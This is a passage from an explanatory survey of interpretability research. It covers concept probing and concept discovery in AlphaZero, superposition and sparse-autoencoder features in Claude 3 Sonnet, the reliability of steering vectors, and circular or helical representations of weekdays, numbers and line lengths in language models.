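The probes don't show whether AlphaZero uses these concepts, and they might be detecting some other property that usually accompanies a concept such as king safety. McGrath and colleagues explain why an intervention would be difficult. For example, if a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook that could capture the queen, moving the queen off that line removes the threat to it but puts the king in check, so two concepts change at once. Researchers could change the activation vector instead, as others later did with Othello-GPT, but this might produce a vector unlike any that occurs in real play.

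McGrath and colleagues write that a separate study of an AlphaZero network trained on the board game Hex examined both how the network represents concepts and how it uses them.

Low accuracy is also hard to interpret. Suppose the network marks a threatened queen by activating a unit for the square where the queen stands. There are 64 such units, and a probe that has to keep most of its weights at zero may use only those for the most common squares, so it would miss some of the information in the network. This may be why concepts involving pawns often had low scores, since pawns are numerous and spread over the board. Other concepts involve judgement, so if a probe fails to predict Stockfish's score for threats, the network may not detect the threats, or it may detect them but weight them differently than Stockfish does.

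The list of concepts is probably incomplete too. Accuracy mostly stops rising after layer 10, so the later layers may be choosing moves or computing things that none of the concepts describe. The researchers also broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns, using a method that needs no labels. They could explain some of these patterns, such as squares that the opponent's pieces can reach along diagonals, but not most of the ones in later layers.

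### How players learn from engines

People had already learned from chess engines, mostly by using them to evaluate particular moves and positions. Players also studied AlphaZero's games and picked out patterns by eye. In Go, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it. An expert also learned the ring attack on KataGo from another program's games. But in all these cases, people could learn only what they noticed themselves.

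It is hard to tell from historical records how much engines have changed human play. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves in recorded games since the fifteenth century. Before 1800, players opened with the king's pawn so often that the variety was equivalent to an even choice among 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, before AlphaZero existed, this had risen to 3.7. AlphaZero's own first moves became less varied during training, going from an even choice among 20 to the equivalent of about 7. The two histories are not directly comparable, because the human records come mostly from fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

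### Finding concepts without labels

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that nobody had defined in advance. They started with positions from AlphaZero's own games where two late versions of the network chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so the differences might reflect something the program learned late in training.

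In each position, AlphaZero's search finds a line of play that it prefers and others that it considers clearly worse. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation vector after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the vector at the same point in a worse one. The researchers look for the vector v with the smallest total weight, Σ |vᵢ|, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The idea is that if the preferred line follows a plan, some property should be stronger at every step of that line. If the plan is to avoid something, they reverse the inequality. (As written, a vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so in practice the program must require some minimum difference.)

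In an invented example with three units, the preferred line gives the vectors (2, 3, 1) and then (1, 4, 2), while the worse line gives (2, 1, 1) and then (2, 2, 1). If the weighted sum of the units must be at least 1 higher for the preferred line at each step, the vector with the smallest total weight is (0, 0.5, 0). The first and third units have zero weight because the second is enough to separate the two lines. With 16,384 units, many vectors can separate a single pair of lines, some of them by chance. The researchers therefore compared the preferred line with several worse lines that branch off at different points.

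### Keeping what is teachable and new

Many of the resulting vectors describe familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could help another network. For each vector, they collected other positions in which it separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

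Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A small set of examples sometimes taught a student as much about a concept as 10,000 or more steps of ordinary training. The students also improved more on random positions, so the examples seem to have taught them something about chess beyond the concept. Requiring a suitable student removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

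The next filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in which each set of activation vectors varies. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector v from k human directions hᵢ and from k AlphaZero directions aᵢ:

novelty = min |v − Σ βᵢhᵢ|² − min |v − Σ γᵢaᵢ|²

The program chooses βᵢ and γᵢ to make each error as small as possible. A positive result means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the result was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original concepts passed both filters.

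This is only an indirect test of whether a concept is new to people. A grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely get a chance to use it, so human games would cover its direction poorly. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, because almost any complicated plan combines ideas that players already know.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters who had held world championship titles. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or last stage, and never named or explained a concept.

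This is a rare test of whether people can learn concepts that a network encodes but that it cannot output in words. Researchers chose the examples using an unnamed vector, and the players had to work out for themselves what to apply to new positions.

| Player | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
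| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The journal article prints player 4's second score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points that it reports fits 7 of 16, as in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).)

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. With this average and this mix of gains and losses, the usual formula gives at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than it would be if the reported standard error were correct.

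A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group, since all four players studied AlphaZero's moves. The student networks effectively had one, because the researchers also trained students on random positions, and even those students improved a little. Grandmasters might also have improved after studying any set of surprising moves by AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study stage may have prompted the players to look for less natural moves in general, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. The new puzzles may also have been easier. A second group who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would help separate these explanations.

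The test counts a move as correct if AlphaZero chose it. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its choices are usually good, but the scores measure only how often the players agreed with it. The test also does not show whether the players later used the ideas in their own games.

The players called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and said some contained "something new". They also found the positions very complicated, and one said a solution was hard to spot even after seeing it.

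In one puzzle, the grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5. Black can drive it back to e3 by moving a pawn to h6, but that pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king, so the detour only appears to waste time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. If the pawn were not on h6, White would be losing.

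Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move. In one continuation, White later sacrifices a pawn near its own king to open the position, an idea the grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmaster missed both moves at first. For this concept, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using short-term threats to achieve longer-term aims, often by improving where the pieces stand. They accept that this description may be incomplete, and that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They compared the concept's vector with those of named concepts and found a link with White's control of space. The players knew most of the individual ideas in the puzzles, but not the combinations. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn to associate certain ideas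 with certain kinds of position and so overlook them elsewhere, while AlphaZero formed its own associations from scratch.

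## Features as directions in Claude 3 Sonnet

Schut and colleagues found new concepts in AlphaZero by comparing good lines of play with worse ones. There is no such comparison for ordinary text, and a language model has to represent far more concepts than anyone could list. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, extracted millions of directions from Claude 3 Sonnet without specifying any concepts in advance. Many of the directions match recognisable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying one can change the model's answers in the way its label suggests. But even the largest set of directions leaves out many things the model can write about, and steering a model this way often fails.

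### More directions than dimensions

A layer of 4,096 units can have at most 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than this by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. This is plausible because the number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a mathematical result cited in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

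In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, one could draw about 100,000 random directions before expecting any pair to have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. With 8,192 dimensions, one could draw about 4 billion.

The cost is interference. Suppose that an activation vector is the sum of its features' directions wⱼ, each of length 1 and multiplied by the strength xⱼ of that feature:

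h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Measuring how far h extends along the direction of feature i gives

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over every j except i

Each unwanted term is small, but they add up. If k other features are active at strength 1 and the directions are random, the error is typically about √(k/d). In 4,096 dimensions, the error is about 0.1 for 40 active features but 1 for 4,096, which is as large as the value being measured. So superposition works only if few features are active at once. This is a reasonable assumption for text, because a sentence about San Francisco has nothing to do with immunology, chess or most other subjects.

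### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks trained on invented data, for which they knew all the features. In one experiment each input x lists the strengths of five features. Each strength is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the five numbers into two and then recover them:

h = Wx

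x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The table W has five columns, which are the directions of the five features in a plane. Training reduces the squared errors, weighted by an importance I for each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The result depends on how often the features are absent. The last column of the table follows from the probabilities.

| Each feature is absent | What the network learns | Inputs with two or more features |
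|---|---|---|
| never | The two most important features get perpendicular directions, and the other three get none | 100% |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features form two pairs that point in opposite directions, and the fifth gets none | 26% |
| 90% of the time | All five features get directions, arranged as a pentagon | 8% |

For simplicity, we can treat the pentagon as regular, with each direction of length 1, and label the features A to E in order around it. If only A is active, at strength 1, the five dot products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU changes the two negative values to 0, which is correct. A slightly negative b reduces the false readings of 0.31 for B and E, and the network's directions are slightly longer than 1, which compensates for the amount b subtracts from A's reading.

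If A and C are both active, the dot products are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. B has the highest reading even though it is absent. Coarse coding has a similar problem when two dots lie close together. Because such errors are rare, the benefit of representing all five features outweighs them.

Without ReLU, the same network never stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explain that it cannot discard negative interference, so an extra feature always adds more error than it removes. In a larger experiment with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the network stored features in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity, giving each feature half a dimension. They doubt that all of this geometry carries over to real networks. The experiment shows that training can produce superposition, but it doesn't measure how much of it a language model contains.

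### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

In a language model, researchers have only the activation vectors and must infer the directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this with the method that others later applied to DINOv2, a sparse autoencoder. Its first layer takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each entry in a dictionary:

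fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Its second layer tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of the dictionary's vectors dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts all the e, c, d and b to reduce the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ |dᵢ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalises the total strength of the active entries. A dictionary with far more entries than dimensions can rebuild a vector in many ways, and the penalty favours those that use few entries. The penalty includes the length |dᵢ| because training could otherwise lower it by making every strength small and every vector long. Researchers don't specify what the entries should mean, but interpret them afterwards from the text that activates them.

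The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate strengths. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5. If a vector consists of a single entry of length 1 and strength 10, the loss is (10 − f)² + 5f, which is lowest at f = 7.5. By the same calculation, an entry with a true strength below 2.5 gets f = 0. Templeton and colleagues believe this shrinkage significantly harms their autoencoders.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and other features

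Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024, computes a vector at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word). Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the vectors from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token.

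One entry in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the text that activates it most strongly mentions the bridge. It is also the most active entry, on average, in the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. Pictures of the bridge activate it too, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits its strong responses better than its weak ones. The same is true of the labels for InceptionV1's curve detectors and CLIP's Donald Trump unit.

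Researchers could not have found most of these features by looking at single units. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in the earlier layers. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, also rated randomly chosen features as easier to interpret than randomly chosen units.

Some features respond to properties that no list of words could capture. One is active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero and invalid inputs, so "error in code" is a better label than "typing mistake". Another responds to the name of a function that adds numbers. If the function "bar" only calls "foo", this feature is active on "bar" when "foo" adds and inactive when "foo" multiplies.

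Entries with similar vectors tend to have related meanings. The entries for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, are near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park are further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Around an entry for immunology, there is one cluster about weakened immune systems, one about particular diseases, and one about vaccines and laboratory techniques. Legal immunity forms a separate cluster some distance away. So the entries do not simply spread out to be as perpendicular as possible, and neither do DINOv2's. Overlap between related features may do little harm, since a network that slightly confuses Alcatraz with the bridge still identifies the right city.

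### What happened when researchers amplified features

To test whether the model uses these features, Templeton and colleagues clamped them, which means holding an entry at a chosen strength throughout the forward pass by adding a multiple of its vector to the activation vector. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) quotes the best-known result. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it had none. With the bridge entry clamped to ten times its highest normal value, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version.

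The effects on code are more precise. With the error entry at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. With the same entry at minus five times its maximum, it gave the output a faulty program would have produced without the fault. With the addition entry at five times its maximum, it gave 3 as the product of 1 and 2 and wrote that the function returns a sum.

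One merit of these tests is that the researchers chose each label from text in which the entry was active, then amplified the entry where it was inactive, and the output still changed as the label predicted. But they set the entries to three to ten times the maximum, strengths that never occur in normal use. Each example also uses a single prompt, and the researchers had selected features that were easy to interpret.

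Removing a feature keeps the model closer to normal conditions. When a prompt has John say that he wants to be alone and ends with "John feels", the model tends to continue with "sad". The researchers set each active feature to zero, one at a time, and found two that mattered most for the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". One responds to a wish to be alone. The other responds to sadness and grief, and it is already active on the words "John feels", before the model has produced its answer.

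### Emotion concepts in a newer Claude model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than Claude 3 Sonnet, to find out why language models sometimes appear to react emotionally. They found internal representations of emotion concepts and examined what these imply for behaviour that matters for safety. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that because training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like traits, the model may develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

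A feature that represents an emotion is not evidence that the model feels it. The sadness feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active because the prompt was about how John felt. Templeton and colleagues also asked the model how it felt and what was going on in its head. The active features included ones for ghosts and souls, robots, and people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. The researchers point out that a model might use emotion features when telling someone that it has no emotions.

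Commenting on the 2026 study, the Luo Lab at Stanford says it is debatable whether such computations can teach us anything about emotions in brains. But it thinks the experiments show that something like psychiatric monitoring and intervention could be useful for language models.

### Strong and weak linear representation hypotheses

All of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, in either its strong form (all features are directions) or its weak form (some features are). The survey by Lee and colleagues lists several counterexamples to the strong form, including language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

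By contrast, almost nothing could refute the weak form. If a search for one feature's direction fails, other features may still have one, and a successful search is no evidence about other features or models. By December 2025, Lee and colleagues had counted 612 papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from that year. Many of these assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it.

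The claim that Claude represents concepts as directions is therefore too vague to test. Lee and colleagues require such claims to name a model, layer, feature and dataset. A testable version would be that halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, on text like that used to train the dictionary, one direction indicates references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Naming the layer also matters for theory, because some of the best-known mathematical arguments for linear representations apply only to a model's last layer.

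The word "direction" is also ambiguous. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish several claims that researchers treat as one. One is that changing a feature always adds the same vector, as in word analogies. Another is that a linear probe can read the feature, and a third is that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions.

The first two claims can involve different directions, so the best direction for reading a feature may be a poor one for changing it. For example, a steering vector and a probe might both be (1, 1). Multiplying the first unit's values by 10 and dividing the later weights on that unit by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the steering vector must then become (10, 1) to have the same effect, and the probe must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to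 0.20.

A plain sum of features has another limit, because it ignores order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the example of the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1, which contain the same three numbers. They propose that networks combine each item with its role by multiplying every number in the item's vector f by every number in the role's vector r, and then add up the results:

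h = Σ fᵢ rᵢᵀ

In "the actor will see the chef", the roles are subject, verb and object. Swapping the actor and the chef changes the sum. After a further linear step, this formula accounted for over 60 per cent of the variation in three large language models' vectors for such sentences. Zhang and McCoy then used it to build analogies, probes and sparse autoencoders that performed about as well as the usual versions. These methods may all depend on the same structure, though the test sentences all had the same form.

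### Split, missing and unexplained features

Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries divide the same concept into different numbers of features. The smallest has one entry for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven more specific ones. Nothing in the method determines which number is right. The loss function rewards rebuilding each vector accurately from few entries, which Templeton and colleagues acknowledge is only a stand-in for their goal of finding features that people can understand.

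The dictionaries also lacked entries for many concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the researchers found entries for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be absent. In a dictionary with N working entries, a concept that occurred roughly once in N tokens had about an even chance of having its own entry. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries to have that chance.

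As a dictionary grows, a larger share of its entries goes unused. In a test on 10 million tokens, about 2 per cent of entries in the smallest dictionary were never active, compared with 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working entries. Templeton and colleagues think finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model.

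The rebuilt vector can contain information that has no entry of its own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives an example in which entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But the rebuilt vectors are incomplete. They account for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, and any of the rest might affect the output.

Even a complete dictionary would not explain how features act on one another. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* how superposition affects the weights as well as the activations. They consider this a central obstacle to explaining how a model works beyond a single example.

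### Steering vectors that work only on average

Most researchers who steer language models take the average internal vector for examples with a behaviour and subtract the average for examples without it, instead of using a dictionary. Ekin and Gandelsman did this with happy and sad prompts. Braun's 2025 thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this kind of steering on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

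The vectors often worked on average, but their effect varied from question to question. Earlier studies that Braun cites found that steering could have no effect on some inputs or push the answer in the wrong direction, and that some behaviours could not be steered at all. Strong steering can also make the model's text worse, and a vector found with one kind of prompt may fail with another.

Braun found two measurements that help predict whether steering will work. The first is how well the differences between pairs of examples agree in direction. If one pair gives the difference (1, 0) and another gives (−0.8, 0.6), their average is (0.1, 0.3), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with either of them, so adding it is unlikely to do much for either case. The second is how cleanly the examples with and without the behaviour separate along the steering direction. Both measurements are poor when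 the behaviour has no single direction, and Braun concludes that this lack of a single direction is why steering fails. The measurements don't establish the cause of failure, but researchers can use them to check a vector before relying on it.

Braun also trained vectors for the same behaviour with seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Successful steering along one direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses exactly that direction.

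### Dictionaries compared with probes

A linear probe may be the better tool if researchers already know which feature they want. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple linear methods. The paper mentions this only as background and gives no figures, so the size of the gap is unclear.

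Templeton and colleagues found the opposite in a few cases where they had very few examples. From the examples they had used to find a dictionary entry, they subtracted the activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as expected, even where the dictionary entry succeeded. A probe trained on hundreds of labelled examples would have much more data to learn from. They acknowledge this and leave open whether the advantage matters in practice.

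*Scaling Monosemanticity* also argues that training a dictionary takes a lot of computation but only has to be done once. Afterwards, a researcher can often find a relevant feature with one or a few prompts, whereas each new probe needs its own set of examples.

The most important argument in "Scaling Monosemanticity" is that a dictionary needs no labels, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for. The paper gives the example of Othello-GPT, where researchers at first missed that the model encodes the board linearly because they had labelled the discs black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". A sparse autoencoder would not have started from that wrong assumption, although someone would still have had to recognise what its features meant.

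Beckmann and Queloz argue more broadly that an entry such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge functions partly like a human concept, because it connects many descriptions and pictures of one thing and affects what the model writes about it. Their argument requires only some good examples, so missing boroughs and split entries don't count against it. It also doesn't require the strong linear representation hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues describe features and superposition as a useful theory that still needs much more testing, and they think it quite plausible that some features occupy several dimensions instead of one direction.

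## Curved representations of numbers, weekdays and line lengths

A single direction works well for representing a feature that varies in strength, such as a reference to the Golden Gate Bridge. It works less well for the days of the week, because they repeat and a straight line never returns to its start. Some language models represent weekdays as points on a circle, and numbers and character counts as points on curves that twist through several dimensions. Experiments that alter these representations show that models use them, but a model that represents the months on a circle may still answer calendar questions by ordinary addition.

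### Finding the circles

Two perpendicular directions are enough to describe every point on a circle, but a sparse autoencoder is more likely to learn many dictionary entries spread around the circle, each similar to its neighbours. This is because its penalty favours using few entries at once, and both perpendicular directions would be active at nearly every point.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used this method to search two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped dictionary entries by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most. In GPT-2, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group's plot, the months in another's, and the years of the twentieth century in a third's. Mistral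 7B also had circles for days and months.

A feature that looks like a circle in a plot might still be a combination of two simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after shifting and rotating the axes, it splits into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and a separate unit for each breed of dog an example of the second. A circle doesn't split in either way, because its two coordinates constrain each other and both are active at most points. When the researchers scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on these criteria, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

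### Two days from Monday

Put Monday at 0°. Each later day then adds 360° / 7, or 51.4°, and a day at angle a has the coordinates (cos a, sin a). Moving forward by an angle b gives

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

Monday is at (1, 0), and adding two days rotates it by 102.9° to (−0.22, 0.97), the position of Wednesday. The same formula works across the end of a week. Saturday is at (−0.22, −0.97), and adding three days rotates it by 154.3°, which has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43. The new coordinates are 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and 0.87 − 0.09 = 0.78, the position of Tuesday.

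Engels and colleagues gave the models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so having them is not enough to answer the questions.

To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circles, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the two coordinates from the activation vector for the day. They then replaced the coordinates with those of another day and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions. For example, if the question asks for the day two days after Monday, replacing Monday's coordinates with Friday's (−0.90, −0.43) should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday. In early layers, this shifted the models' preferences almost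 as much as replacing the whole vector. They also tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

So these models get the day from the circle. But the experiment doesn't show that they compute the answer by moving two steps around the circle, since any method of counting two days forward from Friday would give Sunday.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that language models do use rotation to add ordinary numbers. In their account, a model represents a number a by its size and its position on several circles:

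(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …)

with one cosine and one sine for each period T, such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, the numbers would form a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

To represent 6 + 8 on the circle with period 10, where each unit is 36°, we add the angles for 6 (216°) and 8 (288°). The sum is 504°, which is the same position as 144°, or 4, the last digit of the answer. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, and the angles add up to 50.4°, the position of 14. This gives the rough size of the answer, but 14 and 15 are so close together that a small error could confuse them. Shorter circles, such as the one with period 10, place them farther apart and so give the exact digit.

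In the model that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe in most detail, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn it into an answer. At some layers, this helix, which is described by nine numbers, fits the activation vectors at the end of the question better than the 27 main directions in which those vectors vary. Kantamneni and Tegmark report evidence of the same method in two other models.

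### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by adding numbers, rather than by moving round the circle of months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

In layer 18, the model begins to combine the month with the number of months to add. The researchers could substitute another month with over 95 per cent success just before that layer's neurons acted, but success fell by about 80 percentage points just after, because the combining had begun. The answer does not reliably appear on a circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

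They then copied the part of the vector that encodes the answer from one kind of question to another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying it from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to give 14, and copying in this direction never made the model output a month. When the model had got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying still gave the correct sum, here 30, in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

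The model adds using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than the calendar's 12. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the total, whose activity rises and falls as the sum increases, repeating at one of these periods. They could also steer the model's answers about months and weekdays using probes trained only on addition problems. But they had to scale the coordinates to ten times their normal size, which suggests that other parts of the vector also influence the answer.

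### Rotation or rules of thumb

Nikankin and colleagues have proposed a rival account in which models add by combining many rough rules, much as Othello-GPT does to find legal moves. In a simple version, one neuron might be active when the first number is between 30 and 40, and another when the answer is even. Each makes the answers that fit its rule more likely. Few wrong answers fit all the rules at once, so the rules together can pick out the sum even though no single rule does.

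The two accounts are hard to separate because they may describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 4 looks like it implements a rule when studied alone, but the combined responses of this neuron and those for other last digits form a circle.

One of Feucht and colleagues' results supports the idea that the model represents numbers on circles. When they copied a sum of 14 from a question about months into an addition problem, the probability of 114 also rose, sometimes above that of 14. Circles would explain this if all their periods divide 100, because 14 and 114 would then have the same position on every circle. Rules about the range of the answer should exclude 114 and, if anything, allow neighbours such as 13 and 15. But a model that used rules about digits, with no rule for the hundreds digit, could make the same mistake.

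A better test would rotate one input by 36° on the circle with period 10 and leave the other circles unchanged. If the model adds by rotation, the last digit of its answer should tend to rise by one, whatever the other number is. If it uses separate rules, the effect should be irregular, because the change would trigger some rules and not others.

### Counting characters in a line

Many texts have a fixed line width, and a model that predicts the next token has to predict the line breaks too. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens,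 not letters, so it must have learned how long each token is.

The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku had adapted to every width. When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than lying along a single direction, even though a linear probe after the first layer predicted the count with an r² of 0.985. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation in the averages.

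A sparse autoencoder-like dictionary contained ten features for the count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. At most counts two features were active, so their relative strength gives the position, a graded form of coarse coding. In an invented example, one feature is strongest at 45 and the next at 55, with each fading to zero at the other's peak. At 48 characters their strengths are 0.7 and 0.3, and the weighted average of the peaks is

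0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 55 = 48

If noise changes the strengths to 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate becomes 49. If the peaks were 20 characters apart instead of 10, the same noise would shift the estimate by two characters. The code is therefore approximate, and less precise for long lines. Probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about 5 characters.

To check that Haiku uses the curve, the researchers removed the six dimensions that contain it from an early layer. This made Haiku much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. They also replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts, and Haiku changed where it broke the line. Replacing only the part of the vector within the six dimensions was enough to change the line break.

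The model still has to compare the count with the line width, which it encodes on another curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the dot product is largest when the count and the width differ by a particular amount. Suppose, for simplicity, that both curves are circles on which each character is 2°. A count of 42 is then at 84° and a width of 50 at 100°. A head that rotates the count by 16° aligns them, giving a cosine of 1, so it responds most when 8 characters remain. With 12 remaining, the cosine is still 0.99, so one head gives only a rough estimate. Haiku combines several heads with different offsets for a more precise one.

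The model encodes the space left on the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. A weighted sum can subtract one from the other, and later layers can use the result to predict a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences that disrupt the counting heads, and they compare these sequences to visual illusions.

### Why a quantity might lie on a curve

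A straight line limits what a linear probe can read. Suppose a layer encodes a number x along one direction. A probe can test whether x is above 5, but no weighted sum picks out values near 5, because it can only rise or fall steadily with x. If the layer encodes the point (x, x²) instead, the weighted sum

10x − x² − 24

is positive only when x is between 4 and 6. Bending the line has made a new property readable without adding any information about x.

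Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, makes this connection general. If z is the quantity, its representation is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

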